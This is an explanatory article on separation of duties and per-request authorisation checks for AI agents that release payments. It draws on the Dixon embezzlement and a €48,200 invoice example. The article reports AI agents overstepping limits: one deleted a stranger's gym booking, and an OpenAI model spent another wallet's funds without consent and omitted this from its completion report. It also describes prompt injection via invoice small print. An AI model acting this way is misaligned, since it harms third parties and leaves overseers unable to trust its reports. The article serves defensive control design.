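# Separation of duties and authorisation checks for AI agents that trigger workflows and transactions

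## What are separation of duties and authorisation checks, and what changes when an AI agent starts the transaction?

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process among several parties so that none of them can complete it alone. Accountants have long relied on it, for example by requiring two signatures on a cheque. An authorisation check determines, before an action runs, whether the party requesting it may carry it out. Almost every computer system with more than one user has such checks. Companies now have to apply both controls to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. These agents prepare payments, change records, grant access and start business processes.

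### The Dixon embezzlement

What is probably the largest theft of public funds in the history of Illinois happened in Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, where one official held nearly every power over the city's money. Rita Crundwell became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. On 18 December 1990, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She took a little over $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, the peak year. The FBI arrested her on 17 April 2012. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in February 2013 a federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison and ordered her to repay $53,740,394. (She left prison for a halfway house in 2021, and President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024,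 as Fortune (2024) reported.)

Crundwell's transactions on 8 September 2009 were typical of her method. She wrote two cheques on city accounts, for $150,000 and $200,000, and paid both into the city's Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque on the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and paid it into her secret account. To explain the $350,000, she made up an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project, one of 159 such invoices she produced for the auditors. She then moved $225,000 to her horse-breeding business in time to cover a cheque for a quarter horse. The appeal judges called the scheme "not particularly sophisticated" (*United States v. Crundwell*, FindLaw's text), though in its last six years it took an average of 28% of the city's budget.

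She could do it because she combined several duties. According to Udeh's *Near-unsophisticated fraud*, a teaching case that draws on press and official reports, Crundwell held and signed the city's cheques, kept the invoices and bank statements, did the reconciliations and even collected the mail. The prosecutors' account supports most of this, but not that she did the reconciliations, and Udeh cites no court finding on that point.

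Accountants sort such powers into four duties: authorising a payment (deciding that it may go out), executing it (sending the money), recording it in the books, and reconciling the books afterwards with evidence that the bookkeeper did not produce, normally the bank's statement. Accounting guides often replace execution with custody, meaning possession of the cash or cheques. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, for instance, gives a local government example in which four employees hold custody, recording, reconciliation and authorisation. For an electronic payment the difference is small, since whoever can send money out of an account effectively possesses it.

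Crundwell's theft ended because somebody else did her job for a while. In 2011 she was away for sixteen weeks, and a city clerk stood in for her. According to *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* (Sawayda, 2015), the clerk usually asked the bank only for the statements Crundwell told her to request, but this time she asked for all of them, found an account she had never heard of, and took the statement to the mayor. In the appeals court's shorter account, the statement reached the mayor by accident. For those weeks the city had unintentionally separated reconciling from the other duties, which was enough to expose the theft. The clerk's earlier habit also shows that a person is not much of a check on an official who chooses which papers that person sees.

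### Maker and checker

Banks usually divide these duties between a maker and a checker, an arrangement also known as the four-eyes principle. The maker enters the payee, account number, amount and date, and the banking software stores the entry. The checker, a different person with a separate login, compares the entry with the supporting documents and confirms or rejects it. The software releases the money only after the checker confirms the entry. It should also block makers from confirming their own entries, and computer scientists have developed formal rules for exclusions of this kind.

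Maker-checker controls separate preparing a payment from authorising it. A bank still has to divide recording and reconciling by other means, so regulators look at the whole process. Under the Saudi central bank's *Segregation of Functions* (SAMA, 2019), no single person in a bank branch may have unrestricted power to initiate a transaction, commit the branch to it, pay it and account for it.

Separation of duties has two well-known limits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the internal-control standards for federal agencies, and the current edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), took effect with fiscal year 2026. In it, GAO acknowledges that dividing duties cannot rule out fraud, because two or more employees may collude. GAO also accepts that some offices have too few people to divide the work, and it requires their managers to design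 other controls instead. Dixon, with a part-time mayor and no accountant on staff, might have argued that it was too small to divide the work. But Sawayda reports that after the arrest, a new finance director reorganised the department so that nobody, herself included, could complete an entire process alone. The city paid for more specialised clerks to make this possible.

### An invoice for €48,200

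Suppose a company hands its accounts-payable clerk's work to an AI agent, and a supplier sends an invoice for €48,200. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, then compares the invoice with the purchase order, which is the company's earlier written commitment to buy the goods. The two match, so the agent enters a payment of €48,200 in the payment system. A human maker would now wait for a checker. But the system also lets the agent's account release payments, so the agent could send the money itself.

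A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for software outside the model to read, write, send or pay. Creating the payment and releasing it are separate tool calls. Before each request is executed, other software can hold it and decide whether it may proceed.

Much of the vocabulary for that decision predates AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Today a principal can be any person, agent, service or organisation whose authority bears on whether an action may go ahead. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation is the decision that a given principal may perform a given action on a given target under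 given conditions.

A grant is a limited part of a user's authority that the user passes to an agent for a task, such as the right to prepare payments for invoices that match a purchase order. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by an entitled person or system, that permits one particular action, such as this payment of €48,200 to this bank account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes much the same distinction. It also separates the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. In the example, the agent can call the release function but does not have the authority to release the payment.

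When the agent asks to release the €48,200, it presents a valid credential, and the payment system correctly identifies it as the accounts-payable agent. This authenticates the agent but doesn't establish that the payment is authorised. The payment should not go out if the head of finance has granted the agent only the right to prepare payments, or to release payments of up to €10,000. It should also be withheld if the bank account on the invoice differs from the one the company has on file, or if the manager who has to approve the payment hasn't seen it yet.

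Dixon had the same gap. Crundwell did not have to impersonate anyone at the bank, because as comptroller she really did have the power to move the city's money. She had no right to move it for her own benefit, but a login cannot establish whether a user has that right. GAO likewise expects access controls to authenticate users and then restrict them to the functions that fit their responsibilities.

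### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Four of them bear most directly on the invoice:

- *Least privilege*: give every program and every user only the permissions that the job requires. An agent whose job is to prepare payments gets no permission to release them.
- *Complete mediation*: check every request for authority, and be wary of reusing an earlier answer. The payment system checks the release of the €48,200 even if it let the same agent pay the same supplier last week.
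- *Fail-safe defaults*: refuse unless some rule permits the action. If no rule covers payments to a bank account that is new to the company, the payment waits.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys and put them in different hands. The money leaves only when the payment system has both the agent's entry and a finance manager's approval.

Fail-safe defaults, which block any action not explicitly permitted, are preferable because they make mistakes easier to notice. If the list of permitted actions omits a legitimate one, work stops and someone will soon report it. In the invoice example, a supplier whose payment is stuck will telephone. If the system instead relies on a list of forbidden actions, an omission may never be noticed because work continues as normal, and a thief who receives a payment won't report it.

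Separation of privilege is the principle closest to separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to Roger Needham, who pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. Familiar examples are a bank safe-deposit box with two locks and a nuclear weapon that needs a correct command from each of two people. Once different parties hold the keys, they argued, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can compromise what the lock protects. Crundwell's case was a breach of trust, but accident and deception are the more likely worries with an AI agent, since it can misread an invoice and a forger can deceive it.

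The paper presents these principles as guidance rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, that is a symptom of possible trouble, and somebody should review the design carefully. The same approach makes sense here. A company may have good reasons to let an agent release a €40 payment without a second approval, but it should be able to state them.

### What an agent changes

The company could have automated the invoice years ago with an ordinary script, and a reviewer could have read the code and listed every record and account it would touch. With an agent, the reviewer cannot make that list in advance. Zhou and Zhang explain that in conventional systems, code fixes the sequence of calls and keeps the control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent composes the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. On Monday the agent finds the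 purchase order and enters the payment. On Tuesday, with a similar invoice, it finds no match, searches the mailbox, decides that the supplier has changed its name and starts to edit the supplier's record. Both runs serve the same goal, but they need different permissions, and authorisation for one does not cover the other. This makes least privilege harder to apply, because an administrator has to set the agent's permissions before anyone knows which steps it will choose.

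A human clerk also chooses steps and reads documents from strangers, and some of those documents fool the clerk. According to Sawayda, one of the invoices that Crundwell forged was dated 31 November 2004, a date that does not exist. A clerk reads a sentence on an invoice as a claim by the supplier, but a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection is text in those documents that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a forger might add small print to the €48,200 invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts system must update its record and release the payment today. If the agent complies, it uses its own valid permissions on behalf of someone who has none, a pattern that security researchers call the confused deputy.

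Zhou and Zhang offer a useful way to think about such a line. Information can influence what an agent does without giving it any authority. The invoice may supply the amount, and a trusted supplier directory may supply the bank account, but reading them does not authorise the agent to make the payment. It is hard to get a language model to follow this rule every time, which is a reason to have software outside the model enforce it.

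An agent's speed also leaves less time to catch a problem. Crundwell took $53.7 million over more than twenty years, which gave others chances to notice. Twenty-one payments of €48,200 come to more than a million euros, and an agent with release rights could send them before a checker had finished reading the first invoice. Fast, unattended work also causes its own errors. If the payment system fails to acknowledge a release, the agent may try again and pay the invoice twice. If a manager withdraws an approval while the payment is waiting in a queue, the payment may still go out.

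A company that employs a human clerk gives the clerk a personal login and has someone else keep the ledger. An agent may instead run under a single service account, a login that belongs to a program, with permission to edit supplier records, enter payments, release them and post them to the ledger, because one login was easier to set up. If the same agent also does the month-end reconciliation, it holds all four duties, as Crundwell did. Money can then disappear without anyone being dishonest, because of one misread invoice or one line of small print.

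Rules written for people may not stop one program from running every stage of a transaction because, read literally, they restrict only individuals. The Saudi rule bars a "single individual" from holding the whole chain, and GAO uses similar words about the critical stages of a process. In a note on artificial intelligence in its 2025 edition, GAO tells managers who rely on AI to carry out decisions or actions to design controls for the risks in the AI's data sources and data processing. The note does not mention how to divide duties when one party is software.

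A payment can be correct even when the controls have failed. Suppose the agent releases a €48,200 payment to the right supplier, for goods that did arrive, and the books balance at the end of the month. If the agent was authorised only to prepare payments, nobody with the authority to approve this one did so, and the agent can release the next payment without approval too.

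## Why should an action be stopped when its authorisation is insufficient?

When the accounts-payable agent asks to release the €48,200, the payment system checks whether the agent has the authority to do so. That authority can fall short in several ways:

- *It is missing.* Nobody has granted the agent the right to release payments, or the manager who has to approve this one hasn't done so.
- *It has expired.* The head of finance let the agent release payments while a colleague was on leave, and the colleague came back on Monday.
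- *It is ambiguous.* The head of finance wrote "deal with the urgent invoices", which could mean paying them or only preparing them.
- *The action exceeds a limit.* The agent may release payments of up to €10,000.
- *It came from someone not entitled to give it.* A sales manager approved the payment, but only finance managers may approve payments.
- *Nobody can verify it.* The approval may well exist, but the service that stores approvals is down.

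Ambiguity in an instruction is easy for the person giving it to overlook, because they usually know what they meant. In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, nobody told the agents explicitly how they could use their internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause of the agents' unsanctioned actions.

The company may still want to make a payment that has one of these defects, since the supplier may be genuine and the goods may already be in the warehouse. It could let the payment through and correct the paperwork later, or its software could *fail closed*, which means refusing the action whenever the software cannot complete the check. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults deal with actions that no rule permits. Failing closed applies the same reasoning to checks that fail partway through or never get a response.

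### The case for stopping

A wrongly held payment is much easier to correct than a wrongly released one. If the payment system holds a legitimate payment, a manager can approve it that afternoon and the supplier gets the money a few hours late. After a payment to a forger, the company has to ask the banks to recover the money, which the forger may already have moved. The month-end reconciliation may well uncover the theft, but by then it may be too late to get the money back.

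In an incident in Melbourne with much lower stakes, the agent also could not undo what it had done. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, draws on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about Andrew, who works for an AI company. He asked an agent to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude model, found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

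Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked the agent whether he could move up, but did not ask it to remove anyone. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, and when Andrew told it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Press accounts differ on where this left Andrew. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* reports that he moved to third, which is where removing one person would leave him, while IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he took the first place.

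The agent succeeded because the booking service did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that security specialists compared the flaw to "broken object level authorisation", a common weakness in which a system doesn't check whether a user is allowed to change a particular record. With that check, the service would have rejected the cancellation, and Andrew would have stayed fourth and could have asked the gym about his chances. Instead, the other member could only rejoin at the back of the list, and IBTimes UK's account gives no indication that anyone told them why they had lost their place.

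IBTimes UK notes that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called this a cyberattack, although the headlines do. Anthropic declined to comment, and the gym's software supplier said it does not discuss specific security matters. The law might offer little remedy afterwards. According to IBTimes UK, the relevant offences in Australia's Criminal Code require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class.

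Agents can also destroy valuable data. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), one of OpenAI's models deleted files and whole operational databases without the users' consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is weak evidence for the details. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but an agent with permission to delete the backup could delete that too.

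An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If it misreads one supplier's letter about a new address as notice of a new bank account, it will probably misread the next such letter too. At one invoice a minute, it can handle 480 invoices in an eight-hour day before a manager checks the payments that evening and sees the first mistake. If the payment system holds every payment to a new bank account, the first mistaken payment is held too. A manager who finds three held payments with the same fault can correct the cause.

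The case for stopping an action is strongest when it is hard to undo, such as sending money out or deleting records, or when it affects people outside the company. When a mistake is easy to correct, such as an invoice filed in the wrong folder, reviewing the action afterwards takes less effort than holding it.

### Weighing the loss against the delay

How sure does the company need to be before it lets a payment through? Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong payment goes out, and *c* the cost of delaying a correct one. Letting the payment through costs p × L on average. Holding it costs (1 − p) × c on average, because the delay only matters if the payment was correct. The company should therefore stop the payment when

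p × L > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (L + c). For the invoice, L is €48,200. If a delay costs €40 in late fees and telephone calls, the threshold is 40 / 48,240, or about 0.083%, which is roughly one payment in 1,200. Even if the company is 99.9% sure that the payment is correct, it should hold it.

That sounds extreme, but the arithmetic is easy to follow for a thousand such payments. At 99.9% certainty, one of them is wrong and costs €48,200. Holding all of them delays 999 correct payments at €40 each, which comes to €39,960. The company is €8,240 better off, though almost every payment it held was fine. (A legitimate action that the check refuses is a *false denial*.)

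The threshold depends heavily on both the loss and the cost of delay:

| Payment | Loss if wrong (L) | Cost of delay (c) | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's invoice | €48,200 | €40 | 0.083% |
| The same invoice, where a delay halts production | €48,200 | €5,000 | 9.4% |
| A small invoice | €400 | €40 | 9.1% |
| A very small invoice | €40 | €40 | 50% |

A second approval for €40 payments would be worth the delays only if the company expected errors in at least half of those payments. The company therefore has good reason to let an agent release them without a second approval.

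The thresholds are less precise than they look, mainly because nobody knows p precisely. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.083%, a company would need to see about 3,600 payments in a row without a mistake, and the result would only hold for similar invoices. A forger who finds a type of invoice that fools the agent will send more of them. The agent's overall error rate also understates p for payments that lack their usual approval, because they are more likely to be wrong than an average payment.

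The rule also assumes that holding a wrong payment prevents the loss. If the manager reviewing held payments catches only half of the wrong ones, the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.17%. On the other hand, L counts the loss from only one payment, and an agent may repeat a mistake many times. The rule does not account for who bears the loss either, and cancelling a stranger's place meant no loss for Andrew.

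### Harmless is not the same as permitted

A more basic problem is that the rule treats authorisation as a forecast of harm, when it is also a question of who gets to decide. On 26 June 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's internal research models was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and needed a small amount of test currency, which developers use to try out software and which has no real market value. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had not given the model a funded account or permission to spend from any account it might find. It found a funded account and used it anyway to pay the network's fees.

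The model's reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission. It decided that the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no real-world value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, agrees that the tokens had no real-world value, but adds that the model had no authorisation to collect or spend them. The Block reports that OpenAI, in its report on the case published on 15 October, concluded that a model might rely on its own estimate of the harm when it needs the account holder's consent.

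The cost rule would have favoured spending the money, because L was close to zero and the task was unfinished. But the account holder had not agreed to the spending, and the model had no authority to agree on the holder's behalf. The rule is therefore useful to people who are entitled to risk the money, such as a head of finance deciding which payments need a second approval. An agent should not use it to decide whether it needs permission.

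OpenAI did not find the incident until 25 September, three months later. The model had reported the task as complete without mentioning that it had spent someone else's funds. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026), a payments industry article, considers this relevant to any firm that wants agents to make transactions, because the model made a decision about funds on its own, had access to the keys, and gave an incomplete report of its actions. A company that relied on its agent's summary to catch unauthorised payments would have missed this one.

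The test network did not stop the transaction, because it accepts any transaction signed with the right key. Having the key does not prove that the owner has agreed, just as Crundwell's job as comptroller did not prove that she was spending Dixon's money on Dixon. The missing check therefore had to be on OpenAI's side. OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep models off the live internet in similar cases, and its monitoring software now alerts security staff if a model gets access.

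It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. When OpenAI began publishing reports of this kind in September 2026, it cautioned that they describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The gym incident is also a single case. Together, the reports and the gym incident show that agents sometimes act without permission on ordinary errands, which is enough to justify a check but not to estimate p.

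### When refusal does harm

Failing closed is safe only when doing nothing is safe, and sometimes it isn't. For example, an agent might notice at midnight that someone has changed the bank details of forty suppliers, all due to be paid at six in the morning. It asks the payment system to suspend the payments, but nobody has given it the right to do so, and the managers are asleep. The system refuses, and the payments go out at six.

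Here the refusal caused the irreversible loss. The company could have avoided it by deciding in advance which protective actions the agent may take without asking. Suspending a payment is easy to reverse, so the agent's grant can include it while excluding the right to release anything. With that permission, a mistaken agent could at worst cause delays. Delays can be expensive too, so the grant should cap how many payments the agent can suspend and for how long.

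Companies can't foresee every emergency, so they need emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Say a burst pipe has flooded the warehouse, the contractor won't start work without a €6,000 deposit, and the only manager who can approve it is on a plane. Emergency access might let the duty manager release one payment of up to €6,000 to that contractor within the next hour. The software records who used the access and why, and immediately alerts the accountable owner, the person who answers for the agent. Someone who had no part in the decision reviews it on the next working day.

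Each of these conditions prevents a particular abuse. Without the narrow scope, emergency access would be a second, weaker approval process. The agent must not be able to alter the log, since OpenAI's model left the unauthorised spending out of its own account of the work. Without a review, people would start to use the emergency route whenever the normal one was slow. The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because a forger could then get past an approval just by writing "urgent" on an invoice.

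If the service that stores approvals goes down, failing closed stops every payment, including salaries, and an attacker might take the service down to cause this. Running a second copy of the service makes an outage less likely. The company can also agree beforehand on a manual procedure in which two managers release essential payments directly with the bank. Letting the agent pay unchecked until the service comes back would be worse than stopping payments, because anyone able to take the service down could then get a forged invoice paid.

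The other serious objection is that people will bypass or ignore a check that refuses too often. In the example of a thousand payments, 999 of the 1,000 refusals were false denials. A finance team that spends its day approving good payments will soon want to give the agent permission for everything, or will approve payments without reading them. Either way, the company still pays for the control but gets little from it.

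Emergency access doesn't solve this problem, and a team that uses it every week has probably written its ordinary rules too tightly. A better response is to replace many individual refusals with a few narrow standing permissions. The company might let the agent release payments of up to €2,000 to suppliers it has paid before, using the bank account on file, for invoices that match a purchase order. It can then record false denials and look for rules that cause many of them but rarely stop a bad payment. The objection is a much better argument for fixing badly drawn rules than for releasing the €48,200 payment without its approval.

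### After a refusal

In many systems, an authorisation check has three possible outcomes: *allow* the action, *deny* it, or *ask* someone entitled to approve it while the action waits. Asking makes sense if a person can supply the missing authorisation. When the €48,200 payment exceeds the agent's limit, the payment system can send it to a finance manager. If a sales manager has approved the payment, the system should disregard that approval and ask a finance manager. The system should deny an action outright if the company never permits it, such as paying a supplier on its list of known frauds, because nobody is entitled to approve it.

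If the finance manager doesn't answer, the payment stays on hold and the request expires after a set time. Silence has to count as denial, because otherwise a forger could get an invoice paid by sending it just before a long holiday, when the manager is likely to be away.

The payment system's refusal should also tell the agent which condition the payment failed and whom to ask. A bare error message may lead it to try workarounds. OpenAI's model looked for other funds after it had trouble completing the task within its instructions. The agent's instructions should make clear that it may stop and report a refusal instead of completing the task. Models do not always follow such instructions, so the company can't rely on the instructions alone.

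It also has to apply the same check to every other route to the same result. After a refusal, the agent might try to release the money through the bank's website, ask another agent to do it, or raise its own limit in the settings. It might also split the invoice into five payments of €9,640, each below its €10,000 limit. An *aggregate limit*, which applies to the combined effect of many actions, would stop the split payments. In the gym case, IBTimes UK reports that the website showed members booking limits but the system underneath did not enforce them, so an agent that bypassed the website also bypassed the limits.

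A refusal often comes partway through a job. Before the payment system refuses to release the money, the agent may have marked the invoice as paid in the ledger and told the supplier that the money is on its way, so both the ledger and the message are wrong. The company should decide beforehand which steps to reverse after a refusal and which to leave on hold. Here, the software could remove the "paid" mark but keep the payment entry so that a manager can still approve it. If the approval arrives two days later, the payment system should repeat the check before releasing the money, since the supplier's details or the agent's grant may have changed.

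The message to the supplier can't be unsent, so the agent should not send it until the payment has gone out. More generally, a workflow should leave irreversible steps until as late as possible. Reversing a step also needs authorisation, because an agent allowed to delete entries freely when cleaning up after a refusal could delete the evidence of what it had tried to do.

Retries need particular care. Suppose a manager has approved the €48,200, the agent sends the release, and the connection drops before it gets a reply. Although a manager's silence counts as a refusal, the agent can't assume that a missing reply from the payment system means the payment failed, because the bank may already have sent the money. If the agent tries again, the supplier may receive €96,400.

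The usual solution is to give each payment a single reference, linked to the invoice and its approval. The payment system keeps a list of the references it has processed. When a second request arrives with the same reference, the system returns the result of the first and sends no more money. Programmers call such a request *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The agent must use the same reference on every attempt, because the payment system will treat a retry with a new reference as a new payment. If the system has no way to look up a reference, a person should check the bank's records before anyone tries again.

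## What must the check examine, and where should it sit?

To refuse the right payments, the payment system needs facts about each request. It also has to hold the request at a point that the agent can't go around. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cover both problems in a review of 89 sources, many of them preprints. They describe each request by seven inputs, which look like this for the invoice:

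| Input | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Principal chain (everyone whose authority the request relies on) | The head of finance, who gave the grant, and the accounts-payable agent |
| Operation | Release a payment |
| Target | The company's main bank account |
| Arguments | €48,200, the payee's account number, the invoice number |
| Grant | Release payments for matched invoices, up to €5,000 without approval |
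| Time and context | Tuesday, 11:20; the grant is in force; a finance manager approved the payment at 10:05 |
| Origin of the content behind the request | An invoice that arrived by email; the supplier directory, which finance staff maintain |

The check needs all of these. Without the arguments, it can't distinguish a payment of €48 from one of €48,200. It also needs the principal chain to determine whether the agent is working for the head of finance or for an intern who typed in a request.

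The origin of the content is the least familiar input, because ordinary access checks rarely examine why a program is making a request. Surapani and colleagues argue that the check for an agent has to cover both what authority is available and whether the content that prompted the action was entitled to prompt it. The second part matters for the invoice mailbox because any stranger can write to what the agent is allowed to read.

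The software around the model tracks where each text came from by labelling it on arrival, for example as a manager's instruction, a directory entry or an outside email. The label must stay attached when the agent copies an account number from an email into a payment entry. This is difficult when a model condenses ten emails into a note and acts on the note a week later, and the review lists it as an open problem. A cautious system would give the note the label of its least trusted source.

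The payment system should also look up the facts it checks rather than rely on the agent to supply them. If it relies on the agent to confirm that an invoice matches the purchase order, an agent that has misread the invoice can wrongly confirm the match. The system can take the agent's identity from the credential, the amount and account from the payment entry, and the approval from the service that stores approvals. The agent's explanation may help a person who reviews the payment, but it shouldn't count as evidence in the check.

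### Roles, attributes and relationships

A *role-based* rule attaches permissions to a job, so anyone with the accounts-payable clerk role may prepare payments. Such rules are easy to administer, but the role grants the same permissions for a €40 invoice as for a €48,200 one. A company could create a separate role for each combination of limit, supplier group and subsidiary. With five limits, twenty supplier groups and four subsidiaries, it would have 400 roles.

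An *attribute-based* rule depends on properties of the request, such as the amount, the time of day or the country of the payee's bank. It can be much more precise than a role-based rule, as long as the system has a trustworthy source for each property.

A *relationship-based* rule depends on how the principal and the target are connected. An agent might be allowed to pay a supplier only if that supplier has a contract with the subsidiary the agent works for. The Melbourne gym's booking service lacked a relationship-based rule that members may cancel only their own bookings.

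Surapani and colleagues conclude that agents need a mixture of these and other kinds of rule. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives a small example of such a mixture. Auth0 sells identity software, and its staff created OpenFGA, the open-source program used in the example. A customer-support agent has the job of giving small refunds. The only billing permission available covers every billing operation, so the agent could also pay a $10,000 refund if a customer asked for one.

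In the OpenFGA version, an administrator stores a record that links the agent to a particular order and sets a limit of $50. When the agent tries to refund $75, the software running the agent sends the amount to OpenFGA, which compares it with the stored limit and returns a denial. The stored limit overrides any limit in the request, so an agent can't raise its limit by sending a higher one.

### A policy for the €48,200

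A policy for supplier payments can be short enough for a finance manager to read:

> Release a payment only if all of these conditions hold:
>
> 1. The request comes from the accounts-payable agent, and its grant to release payments is in force.
> 2. The invoice matches a purchase order, or one delivery under a purchase order.
> 3. The payee's bank account is the one that the supplier directory lists for this supplier.
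> 4. The amount is €5,000 or less, or a finance manager has approved this amount to this account in the past seven days.
>
> If only condition 4 fails, hold the payment and ask a finance manager. If any other condition fails, deny it.

Suppose the directory lists an account ending in 4471 for the supplier. The agent enters a payment of €48,200 to that account, a finance manager approves it at 10:05, and the agent asks to release it at 11:20. In a second case, the invoice carries small print about a change of bank, and the agent changes the payee's account to one ending in 9020 after the manager's approval but before asking for the release.

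| Condition | Account ending in 4471 | Account ending in 9020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent and grant | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Purchase order | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Account in the directory | Holds | Fails, because the directory lists 4471 |
| 4. Amount or approval | Holds, because a manager approved €48,200 to this account | Fails, because the approval was for 4471 |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The check denies the payment even if nobody recognises the small print as a fraud. If the supplier really has changed banks, someone in finance can call the number on file, confirm the change and update the directory. A manager then approves the payment to the new account, and the agent submits the request again.

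If condition 4 had required only an approval for the invoice, the manager's approval at 10:05 would have covered the forger's account as well, leaving condition 3 as the only obstacle. Condition 3 gives no protection if the agent can edit the supplier directory, because the agent could add the new account there first and then pass the check. An agent should therefore not be able to change the records that its check relies on.

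### Why one check at start-up is not enough

Many programs have their permissions checked once, at startup, and reuse the result until they stop. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned against doing this with agents. Their joint paper, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, points out that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

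They illustrate the danger with an invented case. A company uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

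The same thing can happen with invoices without an attacker. Suppose the payment system checks the agent's grant at 08:00. At 10:30 the head of finance discovers a duplicate payment and withdraws the grant, but the agent can go on paying suppliers until somebody restarts it. Even if nothing changes during the day, the early check is too general. At 08:00 nobody knows which payments the agent will request, so the system can establish only that the agent may release payments of some kind, not that it may send €48,200 to a particular account.

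The six agencies therefore recommend that a central service verify identity and authorisation for each request. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At a tenth of a second each, the checks for a task with 200 tool calls would add 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters for an invoice due in thirty days, but it would matter for an agent that looks up thousands of records while a customer waits. A company might reuse earlier authorisation decisions for harmless lookups, as long as the software discards them whenever the grant, the policy or the tool changes. It has much less reason to reuse them for payments.

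### Ten payments of €4,820

Another weakness of the policy is that it applies to one payment at a time. Suppose the purchase order covers ten deliveries and the supplier bills each one separately, at €4,820. Every invoice matches a delivery, every payment goes to the right account, and every amount is below the €5,000 limit. The agent releases all ten payments, and €48,200 leaves the company without a finance manager seeing any of them. The supplier may have split the bill for honest reasons, but a supplier that knew about the limit could do the same to avoid scrutiny.

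Auth0's refund example has the same gap. Its $50 limit applies to each refund, with no running total, so twenty $50 refunds would all pass.

An aggregate limit closes the gap. The company could add a fifth condition to the policy:

> 5. A finance manager has approved this payment, or this payment and all others released to this supplier in the past 30 days without a manager's approval total no more than €20,000.

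The first four payments now bring the total to €19,280. The fifth would raise it to €24,100, so the payment system holds it and refers it to a manager, as it does under condition 4.

Unlike the limit on a single payment, this one needs a stored record of earlier payments. The agent must not be able to edit that record, and every route by which the company pays suppliers has to add to it. If the system can't read the total, it should block the payment.

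Two requests can also arrive at the same moment. Suppose three payments totalling €14,460 have gone out, and two copies of the agent each ask to release another €4,820. If the system handles both requests before updating the total, each appears to bring it to €19,280, and both pass. The real total is then €24,100. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the amount in the same step as it checks the limit, so that the total for the second check includes the first request. The system cancels the reservation if the payment fails, but should keep it if the bank hasn't confirmed what happened.

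The company also has to decide which payments count towards the limit. If the limit applies to each agent, adding a second agent doubles the total that can be spent. If it applies to each supplier, a forger with three supplier names gets three allowances, so the company may also want a limit on all unapproved payments. A limit for each calendar day would let an agent spend one day's allowance at 23:55 and the next day's at 00:05. A rolling period, such as the past 30 days, avoids this.

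Information is harder to add up than payments, because an agent can combine facts it was allowed to read separately into something it was never supposed to know. For instance, an accounts-payable agent might work out from invoices, contracts and emails which supplier is about to lose its contract. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and found none that limits such combinations according to the task. Two of them, which track where information came from and where it goes, help partly.

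### When the order of the steps matters

Some rules depend on the order of events, which a payment total doesn't reflect. For example, a company may want to pay for goods only after the warehouse has confirmed that they arrived. The request to release payment looks the same before and after the confirmation, so the payment system has to check whether the warehouse has confirmed delivery.

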